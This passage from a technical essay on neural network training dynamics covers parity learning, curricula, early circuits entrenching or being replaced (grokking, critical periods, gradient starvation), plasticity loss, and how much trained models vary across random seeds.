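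A small example shows where this progress comes from. Two of five bits are hidden, and each bit is +1 or −1, so the parity is the product of the two hidden bits. A single rectifier starts with all five weights at 1, and the loss falls as its output agrees more with the parity. The slope of the loss is $-3/16$ for the weights on the two hidden bits and $+1/16$ for the other three. Gradient descent therefore raises the right two weights on its first step, although neither hidden bit predicts the parity on its own.

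This is possible because the unit switches on or off according to all five bits at once, so its slopes depend slightly on how the bits act jointly. This dependence weakens as the puzzle grows. In the version that Barak and colleagues analyse, with $k$ hidden bits among $n$, distinguishing it from sampling noise takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. For 3 hidden bits among 30, that is about 900 examples, while a planner with clean data needs about 30.

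They also study an idealised network that multiplies $k$ sums together, so its relevant weights depend on one another like the chain of weights in the previous section. They prove that when three or more bits are hidden and $n$ is large, this network has an error of at least 49% for almost all of its training.

Extra units help less with parities than they did with the teacher networks. Barak and colleagues found that widening their networks beyond a certain point no longer shortened the time needed to learn a parity of 3 bits among 40. If training were a random search, doubling the width should roughly have doubled the speed. Most of the training time goes into amplifying a faint signal step by step, and more units can't do those steps in parallel.

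Parity also gives evidence that gradient descent can coordinate layers. In one experiment, a deep network reached nearly perfect accuracy when all its layers trained together, but did no better than guessing when they trained one after another, each only for the immediate improvement it could bring. Small simultaneous changes were enough to build layers that would not have helped on their own.

### Making each step pay

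If the trouble is that incomplete solutions earn nothing, then rewarding them should remove it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, show how much difference this makes by comparing two functions of three hidden bits:

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3 .$$

Training can learn $h_2$ more easily than $h_1$, even though $h_2$ contains $h_1$. The bit $z_1$ correlates with $h_2$ by itself, so training can pick it up straight away. Once some units respond to $z_1$, adding $z_2$ gives them the second term, and adding $z_3$ then gives them the third. No single bit or pair of bits correlates with $h_1$.

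For two-layer networks in a particular limit of large width and a single pass through the data, Abbe and colleagues prove that $h_2$ can be learned from a number of examples proportional to the total number of bits, while $h_1$ can't. In general, a function can be learned from that few examples only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. This condition is also sufficient, apart from some rare symmetric exceptions. So $z_1+z_1z_2z_3$ fails because its second term adds two new bits at once, while $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ passes because the four single bits come first. A sum of easy terms and one hard term can therefore be far easier to learn than the hard term alone.

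Another way to provide the missing steps is to train a network on intermediate answers. Kim and Suzuki break a parity of 8 hidden bits into 4 products of two bits, 2 products of those, and a final product. When the loss includes all 7 results, and training supplies the correct earlier results at every stage, their simplified transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update. If it has to generate the intermediate results itself, it still learns quickly, provided it can check them against extra data. Some of this speed comes from the transformer's built-in function for multiplying pairs.

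Several later papers arrange the steps as a curriculum. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) breaks the puzzle into the parity of the first hidden bit, then the first two, and so on. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) starts with a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps, then removes those steps one at a time. With 9 hidden bits among 20, and so 167,960 possible sets, the transformer gradually concentrated its attention on the right bits until it needed no written steps.

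In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the model forms its own internal token in each phase of training and can use that token in the next, without anyone specifying what the intermediate steps should contain. This method did substantially better than a curriculum that only changed the data. But the designers still chose the sequence of tasks, and in the theoretical version each phase adds exactly one bit.

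In all of these methods except the staircase, someone who understands the structure of the puzzle supplies the path. That person does the planning, and gradient descent only has to follow a sequence of small improvements. Bengio similarly hypothesized that human brains learn by local improvement and would get stuck on abstract ideas without hints from other people. Staircase functions are more encouraging for ordinary training because the path is part of the task itself, but how closely real tasks resemble them is an empirical question.

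### Does a low training loss settle the matter?

The results above come from puzzles and tiny networks, and may not carry over to large networks, where gradient descent routinely brings the training loss close to zero. A planner couldn't lower that loss much further. Theory partly supports this view. Martinelli and colleagues cite proofs that extremely wide networks have no bad local minima under general conditions, and the experiments with spare units suggest that much less width is often enough.

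This is a good argument about training loss on a fixed set of examples, but it doesn't carry over to everything we might want from a trained network. A network could fit 1,000 parity examples by memorising them or by finding the 3 hidden bits. Both solutions have zero training error, but the first would get about half of all new strings wrong and the second none. A planner that looked only at the training loss would have no reason to prefer the second. When Barak and colleagues limited the number of examples, some runs reached zero training error early and zero error on new strings much later.

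Networks with equal loss can also differ in their internal organisation. The pairs of units in Martinelli and colleagues' channels perform a different computation from ordinary units, although the loss is about the same. We therefore can't conclude from a low loss that the parts of a network ended up in the arrangement a planner would have chosen, unless the planner cares only about loss.

The objection is also weaker for large language models, whose loss doesn't approach zero. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because many sentences can continue in more than one way. Nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable, or how low it could go for a model of a given size, so there is no known minimum to compare it with, like the teacher's loss of zero.

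If two training runs use the same design and data and one reaches a lower loss on new text, the other must have missed an improvement at least as large as the difference. But if both reach the same loss, they may have missed the same improvement. Even a thousand runs with the same loss wouldn't rule this out. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, 94% of the largest student networks ended at bad minima even though a perfect solution existed.

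The parity results suggest that such a shared failure could occur if predicting some kinds of text depends on several facts that are useful only in combination. Every run could then stay at the same plateau until its training budget runs out. Barak and colleagues leave open how far natural language and computer programs contain subtasks of this kind. Researchers couldn't identify such a subtask from the loss curve alone, because the curve would be flat both for a skill that the model was slowly acquiring and for one that no model of its size could learn.

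## Can a circuit learned early block a better one?

In the six-unit student network, correcting the sixth unit alone would have raised the loss, because the other five were already doing part of its job. The same kind of problem can develop over time. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit only as much as that would lower the loss now, so once one circuit handles a case, a better circuit for that case gets little reinforcement. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on how much a network's training history matters, lists early features that "kill gradients" as one possible reason the order of learning could shape the final network.

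### How the learning signal fades

Consider a network that chooses between two labels. Let the margin $m$ be its score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one, so that a negative margin means a wrong answer. The logistic loss, the standard choice for such tasks, is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for each example. If a small increase in some weight raises the margin at the rate $r$, it lowers the loss at the rate

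$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\times r .$$

The first factor, the learning signal, is the same for every weight in the network on a given example. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0, about 0.12 when the margin is 2, and about 0.007 when the margin is 5.

At the start of training, the margin is close to zero, so every circuit that could raise it gets a signal of about 0.5. The circuit that raises it fastest grows first. By the time that circuit has brought the margin to 5, the signal is 75 times weaker for all circuits, including a half-built one that would have performed better. Squared error has the same effect because its signal is proportional to the remaining error.

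Examples that the early circuit gets wrong still provide a strong signal. Suppose it gets 950 of 1,000 training examples right with a margin of 5 and the other 50 wrong with a margin of −5. The total signal has fallen from 500 at the start to about 56, and the 50 exceptions supply almost nine tenths of what remains. That is plenty for building a better circuit, but almost no signal would remain if the early circuit got every training example right, even if it would fail on new data.

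### Late or never?

The signal never reaches exactly zero, so it might seem that a better circuit would only arrive late. But it may never arrive if several of its parts have to grow together. Let an early circuit and its rival each be a chain of three weights that multiply together, with all the weights in a chain equal. The early circuit's weights are $u$ and the rival's are $v$, and the margin is

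$$m=u^3+2v^3 .$$

The rival is better in that it contributes twice as much as the early circuit when their weights are the same size. Gradient flow changes $u$ at the rate $su^2$ and $v$ at the rate $2sv^2$, where $s$ is the learning signal. Both rates contain the same $s$, so $1/v-2/u$ never changes.

If the weights start at $u=0.3$ and $v=0.1$, this constant is about 3.33. As training continues, $u$ grows without limit, but $v$ never gets above 0.3, so the rival never contributes more than 0.054 to the margin. If the early circuit is missing, $v$ still starts at 0.1 but grows without limit.

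This doesn't hurt training loss, which falls towards zero either way. That changes if we add weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With a pull of 0.01 times the weight's size, the early circuit settles at a margin of about 5.15, where the signal is about 0.006. The rival's weights now shrink unless they are already above 0.86. In this run they peak at about 0.2 and then shrink towards zero.

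Weight decay in effect adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. With that penalty included, the network ends with a loss of about 0.051, while the rival alone would have reached 0.034. No small change lowers the loss, because the early circuit is at its best size and the rival is so small that growing it slightly would add more to the penalty than it would take off the rest of the loss. This is entrenchment in the strict sense, since the early circuit persists only because it grew first.

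In many cases, it would do no harm for an early circuit to keep another from developing. If the two would give the same answers on all data, the network gains little from having both. The early circuit does harm only if it does worse on new data than the other would have, or if it takes up weights and units that a better solution needs.

### What economists learned from keyboards

Economists have long argued about a similar pattern, which they call lock-in. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user, 11 to its second, 12 to its third and so on, while technology B is worth 4 to its first user, 7 to its second, 10 to its third and so on. The first user chooses A. So does everyone after that, because A keeps getting better while B, with no users, is still worth 4. Yet from the fifth user onwards, each would have been better off if everyone had chosen B.

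W. Brian Arthur analysed races of this kind in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) and showed that when users differ in their tastes, who happens to choose first can decide which technology wins. Paul David had already given the best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that the Dvorak typewriter layout was faster, but that the standard layout survived because typists, machines and training courses had adapted to one another.

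The vanishing signal differs somewhat from Arthur's races, in which the leader pulls ahead because each new user makes it more valuable. In the three-weight example, the early circuit leaves little need for a better one, much as a household with a refrigerator has little use for a second, slightly better one. But networks can have both problems. Later layers adapt to what earlier layers produce, so replacing an early circuit means changing everything that relies on it.

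Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the wartime tests favouring Dvorak were badly designed, and that a more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They also pointed out that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can make money by organising the switch. A standard's persistence is therefore poor evidence of waste unless we also know that a better alternative exists and that switching to it would be worth the cost.

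No entrepreneur can organise the switch during training, so that part of their argument doesn't carry over. But researchers have an advantage over economic historians, since they can train the same network again with a different history and compare the results.

### Shortcuts that use up the signal

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea into a theory and tested it. In one example, a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the groups, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the groups are shifted slightly so that a straight line can just separate them, the network uses only the horizontal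 coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and switching to Adam all failed to produce the curved boundary.

Their theorem covers networks so wide that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. It shows that when two features overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. But with the small penalty on large weights that their analysis includes, the loss of such a network is convex and has a single minimum. The order in which the network learns the features therefore can't affect where it ends up, and a global planner minimising the same loss would end up with the same reduced response to the weaker feature.

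The experiments used ordinary networks, where timing might matter. In one, networks sorted handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Pezeshki and colleagues coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A network trained in the usual way got 23.7% of the test images right, much worse than guessing. Test accuracy rose to 68.4% when they penalised large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature.

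The improved network learned the shapes as well as the colour, so the early feature had kept a useful one from developing. But colour was the better guide on the training data. It matched the label about 85% of the time, while shape could match at most 75% because some labels were deliberately wrong. Training accuracy fell from 91% to 70% with the new penalty, so the usual method did well at fitting the training data. The researchers also used the test data to choose their settings, which they acknowledge isn't normally possible.

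A more realistic test was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training examples. The new penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version had four settings that the researchers tuned separately for the two hair colours. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features protects a network from overfitting when new data resemble the training data.

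### Histories that leave a lasting mark

A fairer test of entrenchment is to train two networks on the same data at the end and vary only the earlier training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) did this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They first trained a network on blurred versions of small photographs of objects, then gave it 160 full passes through the sharp images, the same number that a network trained only on sharp images received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was much higher, up to three times as high. Blurring the images for 40 passes did the most damage when it came around pass 30, while the network was improving quickly, and had little or no effect later.

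Other disturbances did less harm. Networks first trained on upside-down images or systematically swapped labels recovered fully. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting damage, but less than blurring. This counts against the idea that the network merely missed out on useful practice, because noise, unlike a blurred image, contains no information about the objects.

Achille and colleagues also estimated how strongly the network's output depended on the weights in each layer. It depended most on the middle layers after normal training, but on the top layer after training on blurred images. If the blur ended early, the middle layers regained their importance, but if it ended late, the balance between layers hardly changed.

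The vanishing signal could explain this pattern. A network that has memorised the right labels for blurred images may already get many of the sharp versions right, which leaves little error to teach the middle layers fine detail. A network trained on noise would start with large errors on real images. But Achille and colleagues didn't measure the learning signal at the switch, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

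*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later showed that critical periods also appear in a much simpler setting, networks with no nonlinear function between layers. There they depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data, and different sources of information compete to be learned. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) takes critical periods as established and looks for a way to tell when one occurs in a given training run, so that engineers can save resource-intensive measures for when they make a difference.

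Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that early training did lasting harm even when the images were undamaged. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset until it stopped improving, then continued on the whole dataset. They trained a second network on the whole dataset from new random weights. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but with plain stochastic gradient descent the first classified 51.7% of new images correctly and the second 56.2%. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. A few passes through the half dataset were enough to do harm. In the same test with logistic regression, which has a convex loss, the early training made no significant difference.

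These experiments show that a better alternative exists, which is evidence the keyboard debate lacked. With some choices of step size and batch size, the first network could catch up, but only by training for about as long as a new one. The networks that caught up kept little trace of their earlier weights.

Ash and Adams found a remedy that needs less computation: shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little random noise before the new data arrive. Shrinking may help by strengthening the learning signal. In a network of three rectifier layers without biases, halving every weight divides the output by 8. A margin of 5 becomes 0.625, and the learning signal rises from 0.007 to 0.35, although the network still gives the same answers. Consistent with this, Ash and Adams found that the old examples produced much smaller gradients than the new ones after an ordinary warm start, and that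 shrinking the weights brought the two closer together.

### When pre-training gets in the way

Engineers usually pre-train a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a narrower task. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) tested when pre-training helps by training some models on English text and then Python code, and others on Python alone. Pre-training helped greatly when there was little code to learn from. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it helped about as much as adding 1,000 times that amount of code.

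With plenty of code, the smallest models did better without pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much code a model of a given size needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, small pre-trained models never caught up with those trained only on Python, an effect the researchers call "ossification". This is the clearest sign that pre-training can permanently harm a language model, but it comes from models with about a million weights. The researchers say that better tuning, which they didn't investigate, might have removed the gap, and that large models may behave differently.

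A model trained on English makes many mistakes on Python, so it gets a strong signal as soon as it starts training on code. The vanishing signal therefore isn't an obvious explanation here. The early training must have left weights that the signal changes in less useful ways, perhaps because existing circuits take up capacity or keep the weights in a region with poorer solutions.

### An early lead that wears off

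These studies compare whole networks and don't identify the circuits involved. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened on a specific structure in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, some of BERT's attention heads suddenly specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

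Chen and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged attention to grammatically related words. The loss then dropped earlier than usual, at about 6,000 steps, as the model learned another strategy that seems to rely more on distant words. This suggested that the grammatical heads normally compete with something useful. If so, holding them back briefly might give the other strategy time to develop.

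Applying the penalty for the first 3,000 steps helped only temporarily. After 100,000 steps, these models had a loss of 1.75, compared with 1.77 for ordinary models, but after 300,000 steps both had a loss of 1.55. The grammatical heads had delayed some progress, but there is no sign that they permanently kept the model from a lower loss.

Holding the heads back for longer did block them. When the researchers removed the penalty after the other strategy had taken hold, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never happened, and the models were worse at 100,000 steps. They were worst when the penalty ended while the other strategy was just emerging. This is good evidence that one mechanism in a language model can keep another from forming. But the better mechanism formed in ordinary training and failed to form only because of an artificial penalty. The researchers also trained only three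 models for each setting.

### Networks that gradually learn less

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave networks a long series of new tasks rather than a single change of data. Networks trained with standard methods gradually became less able to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. This happened both on problems made from a large collection of photographs and on problems where the network learned from rewards. An earlier paper on the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes a remedy called continual backpropagation. Alongside gradient descent, it regularly finds units that do very little and gives them new random weights, which frees capacity that gradient descent alone would have left idle.

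Until recently, few researchers had tested this on language models of realistic size. For *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual words. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and then started again with the first language. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight.

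At first, more training on other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually it made Vietnamese harder to learn, in models of every size. The smallest began to get worse after the first round, while one with 83 million weights began only after the seventh. For a model with $P$ weights, the decline starts after roughly

$$1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of data aren't necessary.

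This is evidence of slower learning. The score was the average loss over a fixed amount of Vietnamese training, and a model that learns slowly could still catch up with more training. The effect was also fairly small, and it doesn't show that useful early circuits blocked later learning. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer had become nearly inactive, but the model with 12 million weights declined the most, and its inactive units didn't increase after the fifth round. None of the changes the researchers measured inside the models explained the decline.

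*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives another reason to distinguish plasticity loss from critical periods. It reports, with theory and experiments, that deep linear networks can keep learning new tasks indefinitely. But these networks also have critical periods, so plasticity loss can't be the only reason early training has permanent effects.

Evidence from larger models points to worse final results as well as slower learning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) examines models after unusually long pre-training. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' summary, models with 1 billion weights did worse after fine-tuning when pre-trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent harm at 2 trillion. The formula above predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller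 size and 9 trillion for the larger. The match is encouraging, but these predictions extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula.

Springer and colleagues' models also became more fragile, so that even simple random changes to their weights did more damage. Fine-tuning may therefore have hurt the models by disrupting what they had already learned, which is a different problem from an early circuit resisting replacement. The paper's theory predicts the most damage when the new task differs most from pre-training.

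*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) showed that the choice of weight decay in pre-training affects how well a model adapts later. Models with up to 4 billion weights were pre-trained with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned on twelve tasks. Among models with a billion weights trained on 140 tokens per weight, the usual decay setting of 0.1 gave a lower loss after pre-training than 0.3 did, but the models trained with 0.3 did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In the three-weight example, weight decay eliminated the better circuit, but it also stopped the early circuit from growing without limit. The experiments suggest that the benefit of keeping established weights small is often greater than the harm of eliminating small rival circuits, at least when the model still has something new to learn.

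## How much does the finished network depend on the path of its training?

When an early circuit blocks a better one, the finished network depends on the order in which it learned, but this is only one form of path dependence. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger split the subject into eight questions that experiments could settle separately. Five of them matter most here. If we train a network several times and change only the random numbers, how much do the results differ? Do they fall into a few distinct clusters or spread along a continuum? Once a network enters a cluster, does it stay there? Do circuits learned early survive to the end? Can a small intervention early in training change the outcome?

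Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the answers are correlated, so that a single scale could rank training processes from low to high path dependence. They say they have no proof of this, and it is easy to construct cases where the answers aren't correlated.

In the earlier two-weight example, the change in the loss is $0.1a+0.1b-ab$. If every run starts with both weights somewhere between 0 and 0.1, every run ends with both at zero, so the variance between runs is zero. Yet adding 0.1 to both weights at the start sends every run to the far corner, where the loss is 0.8 lower, so the outcome is still as sensitive to early intervention as it could be.

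Whether early circuits survive training does not determine how much the finished networks vary between runs. If every run learns the same circuits first and keeps them, the finished networks are alike. The networks can also differ when no early circuits survive, if chance decides which new circuit replaces the old ones late in training.

### When a general solution replaces a memorised one

Grokking is the best-known case of training replacing a network's early solution with a different one. The network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Long after its training error has almost vanished, it suddenly starts to get new examples right. The usual test task is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock face. If the clock has 113 hours instead of 12, there are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trains on only some of them.

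In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task with 40 different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. The training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on unseen sums rose. Later, the loss on unseen sums also fell sharply.

Why would a network with almost no training error build anything new? Much of the answer is weight decay, and a variation on the three-weight example from the previous section shows how it can work. Let the memorising circuit and the general circuit each be a chain of two equal weights instead of three, so that the margin on the training examples is

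$$m=u^2+2v^2 .$$

The general circuit, with weights $v$, also works on new examples, while the memorising circuit does nothing for them. With the same weight decay of 0.01 as before and a learning signal $s$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=(s-0.01)\,u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=(2s-0.01)\,v .$$

Suppose $u$ starts at 0.3 and $v$ at only 0.001. The memorising circuit brings the margin to 3 within about 8 time units, then levels off as the signal approaches 0.01, where the push from the loss balances the decay of its weights. The same signal pushes the general circuit twice as hard, so its weights keep growing by about 1% per time unit, however small they are. After about 370 time units, the two circuits contribute equally. The signal then drops below 0.01, and the memorising circuit's weights shrink towards zero.

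The general circuit overtakes the memorising circuit because it reaches the same margin with a smaller penalty on its weights. Without weight decay, it would do so only at a margin of about 8,000, which no training run would reach. Halving the weight decay roughly doubles the time it takes to overtake.

Weight decay had the opposite effect in the three-weight example, where it removed the better circuit and entrenched the early one. In a two-weight chain, the loss gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the gradient and the decay shrink together as the weights get smaller. In a three-weight chain, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which is far smaller when all the weights are small, so the decay outweighs it. Whether a more efficient circuit replaces an early one can therefore depend on how many of its parts have to grow together.

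Real networks are much more complicated than this, but some measurements fit. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi, Stapleton and several others, reports that the weights typically shrink exponentially during the long wait before grokking, and that the length of the wait appears to follow a power law as weight decay varies by a factor of more than 10,000.

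### Same destination, different routes

To compare the routes of their 40 runs, Hu and colleagues described each saved copy of the network by 14 statistics, such as the overall size of its weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each copy to one of a few hidden states and estimates the chances of moving between states. All the modular-addition runs reached low loss in the same state. Some went there directly, while others detoured through one or two other states and needed thousands more passes through the data to finish.

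The quickest runs had a moderate drop in overall weight size just after memorising the training data. Slower runs had a smaller or larger drop, so faster shrinking wasn't always better.

Small changes to the network's design and training removed the detours. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activity within a layer, and used less data per step, the network learned about 30 times faster and all runs followed the same sequence of states. The researchers could also make runs diverge where they previously had not. Forty runs of a standard image classifier all followed one route until the researchers removed two features that stabilise training. After that, 29 runs took a fast route that averaged about 3,500 steps, and 12 entered a slow one that averaged about 7,300 (a run could do both). So even for a fixed task, how much runs vary depends partly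 on how the network is designed and trained.

Fourteen statistics can't show which circuits a network contains, so two runs in the same hidden state may still work differently inside. To compare networks in more detail, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 70% of the sums modulo 113 and changed only the scale of the starting weights. Large starting weights led to grokking, while small ones led to steady learning, in which accuracy on the training sums and unseen sums improves together.

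Both routes led to the same features. The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed evenly around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. A neuron that uses this method responds to a wave that completes a whole number of cycles around the circle. In both kinds of network, most neurons responded mainly to one such wave. A measure of this concentration, which is about 0.5 for a single wave, averaged 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning.

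In modular addition, the training path had little effect on which features the networks learned, but it sometimes had a large effect on how compactly they stored them. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Networks that had grokked all tolerated about the same amount of deletion, while steadily trained networks tolerated more when their starting weights had been smaller. This difference disappeared when each training step used 200 examples instead of 64, and it didn't appear in a second task, classifying snapshots of a simple physical model of magnetism.

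Replacement may also be less sudden than the accuracy curve suggests. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the internal representation improves slowly but continuously before grokking becomes visible. In the two-weight model, the general circuit also grows for hundreds of time units before it contributes much to the output. Manning-Coe and colleagues saw steady internal progress before accuracy jumped in modular addition, but found no sign of it in the magnetism task. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) offers a theory in which the internal states before and after grokking are distinct, and all the weights specialise in the target afterwards.

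### An ability that appears and then fades

Grokking replaces a bad solution with a good one, but training can also remove a useful ability. Singh and colleagues described such a case in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). In-context learning means using examples in the input to answer a question, without changing the weights. The researchers trained transformers on sequences of images and labels. The network could label the last image either by copying the label from a matching example earlier in the sequence or by recalling a label stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, but recall of stored labels later replaced it while the training loss continued to fall.

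A circuit can therefore form early, work well and later disappear. Anyone who tested for in-context learning halfway through training would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the finished network.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning gives way to a hybrid strategy, which stores labels in the weights but still depends on the context. The hybrid competes with in-context learning but also shares some of its parts. In their set-up, in-context learning emerged quickly only because the hybrid was slowly growing. This complicates the question of whether circuits survive, because an ability can vanish while some of the parts that produced it remain in use.

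### Training again with another seed

Grokking experiments use tiny networks and artificial tasks. For language models, the best evidence comes from repeating all of pre-training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to an existing set of models, which gave ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same text and settings for 143,000 steps, but the seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

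Models of the same size trained with different random seeds had similar average scores on multiple-choice tests. The only two outliers were runs of the largest model, in which the loss spiked during training. Classifiers trained to read grammatical and semantic information from the models' internal activity also gave similar results across seeds.

Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For most of training it was about 0.5. If all four options are equally popular, this means that two models choose the same option on five questions out of eight, compared with two by chance. So models with nearly the same score often got different questions right. Their circuits may still be similar, because a tiny difference can change an answer when a model gives two options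 almost the same probability.

The researchers also used Hu and colleagues' method to test whether a run's early history predicts its final score. In the two outlier runs, the weight statistics became unusual long before the scores fell. But reliable prediction across runs required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

The seed can determine whether a small model learns a specific skill at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds at each of the same five sizes. In one task, the model sees a sequence that starts with 1 and ends with 9, then sees it again up to 8 and has to complete it with 9. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The training step at which a model learned the skill varied from seed to seed, and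 larger models learned it earlier on average.

The change was abrupt and depended on several attention heads with complementary roles. One head attends to the previous word, another finds the item to copy, and both are necessary for the task. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from a model's first saved copy with the skill and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. Transferring the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. This resembles the earlier saddles, where each part is of little use until the others develop, although the experiment doesn't show that these models were near a saddle.

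### Two peaks or a long wait?

Zhao, Qin and colleagues used far more seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), so they could see the whole distribution of outcomes. In one experiment they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the scores had two peaks, one for networks that could handle the longer numbers and one for networks that mostly couldn't. As the networks got larger, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common score jumped abruptly at a certain size, which could make the skill seem impossible for smaller networks.

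Results can have two peaks even when the runs differ only in how long they take to learn a skill. Suppose every run would eventually learn it, after anywhere from 50,000 to 250,000 steps. If training stops at 143,000 steps, some runs will have the skill and others won't, so the results will have two peaks. The differences that Baherwani and colleagues found in small models could also be differences in timing rather than permanent ones.

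A test of English grammar provides better evidence of distinct clusters. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 transformers for each setting to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will run", the correct question is "Will the dog that can bark run?" A network could learn the grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, or a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" Both rules fitted the training questions, so only the test sentences showed which rule a network had learned.

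When 90% of the training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% on the test and some scored 0%. Those that scored 0% had learned to apply the other rule consistently. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% and seldom applied either rule consistently. Scores can therefore form clusters as networks grow, because only a sufficiently capable network can follow one rule throughout.

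Zhao and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5, with about 500 million weights. Repeating its pre-training would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies, gave each one new random weights in its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored almost zero and another scored 25% or more. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format with every seed.

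The distribution of exam results across seeds had two peaks even when the researchers measured loss instead of counting correct answers. Loss on the general training text had a single smooth peak across the same number of seeds.

### One path through the space of predictions

Networks can look much more alike if we compare their predictions across a whole dataset. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations that differed in design, size, training method and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models to compare.

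Each model assigns a probability to each of 10 labels for each of 50,000 training images, so we can picture it as a point in a space with 450,000 dimensions. Training moves that point along a path from roughly equal probabilities to the correct labels. Although the paths could have gone almost anywhere, a three-dimensional map preserved 76% of the structure of the distances between models, by the measure that Mao and colleagues used. For predictions on new images, it preserved 63%. The network's design affected its path most, followed by the training method, while different starting weights led to very similar paths.

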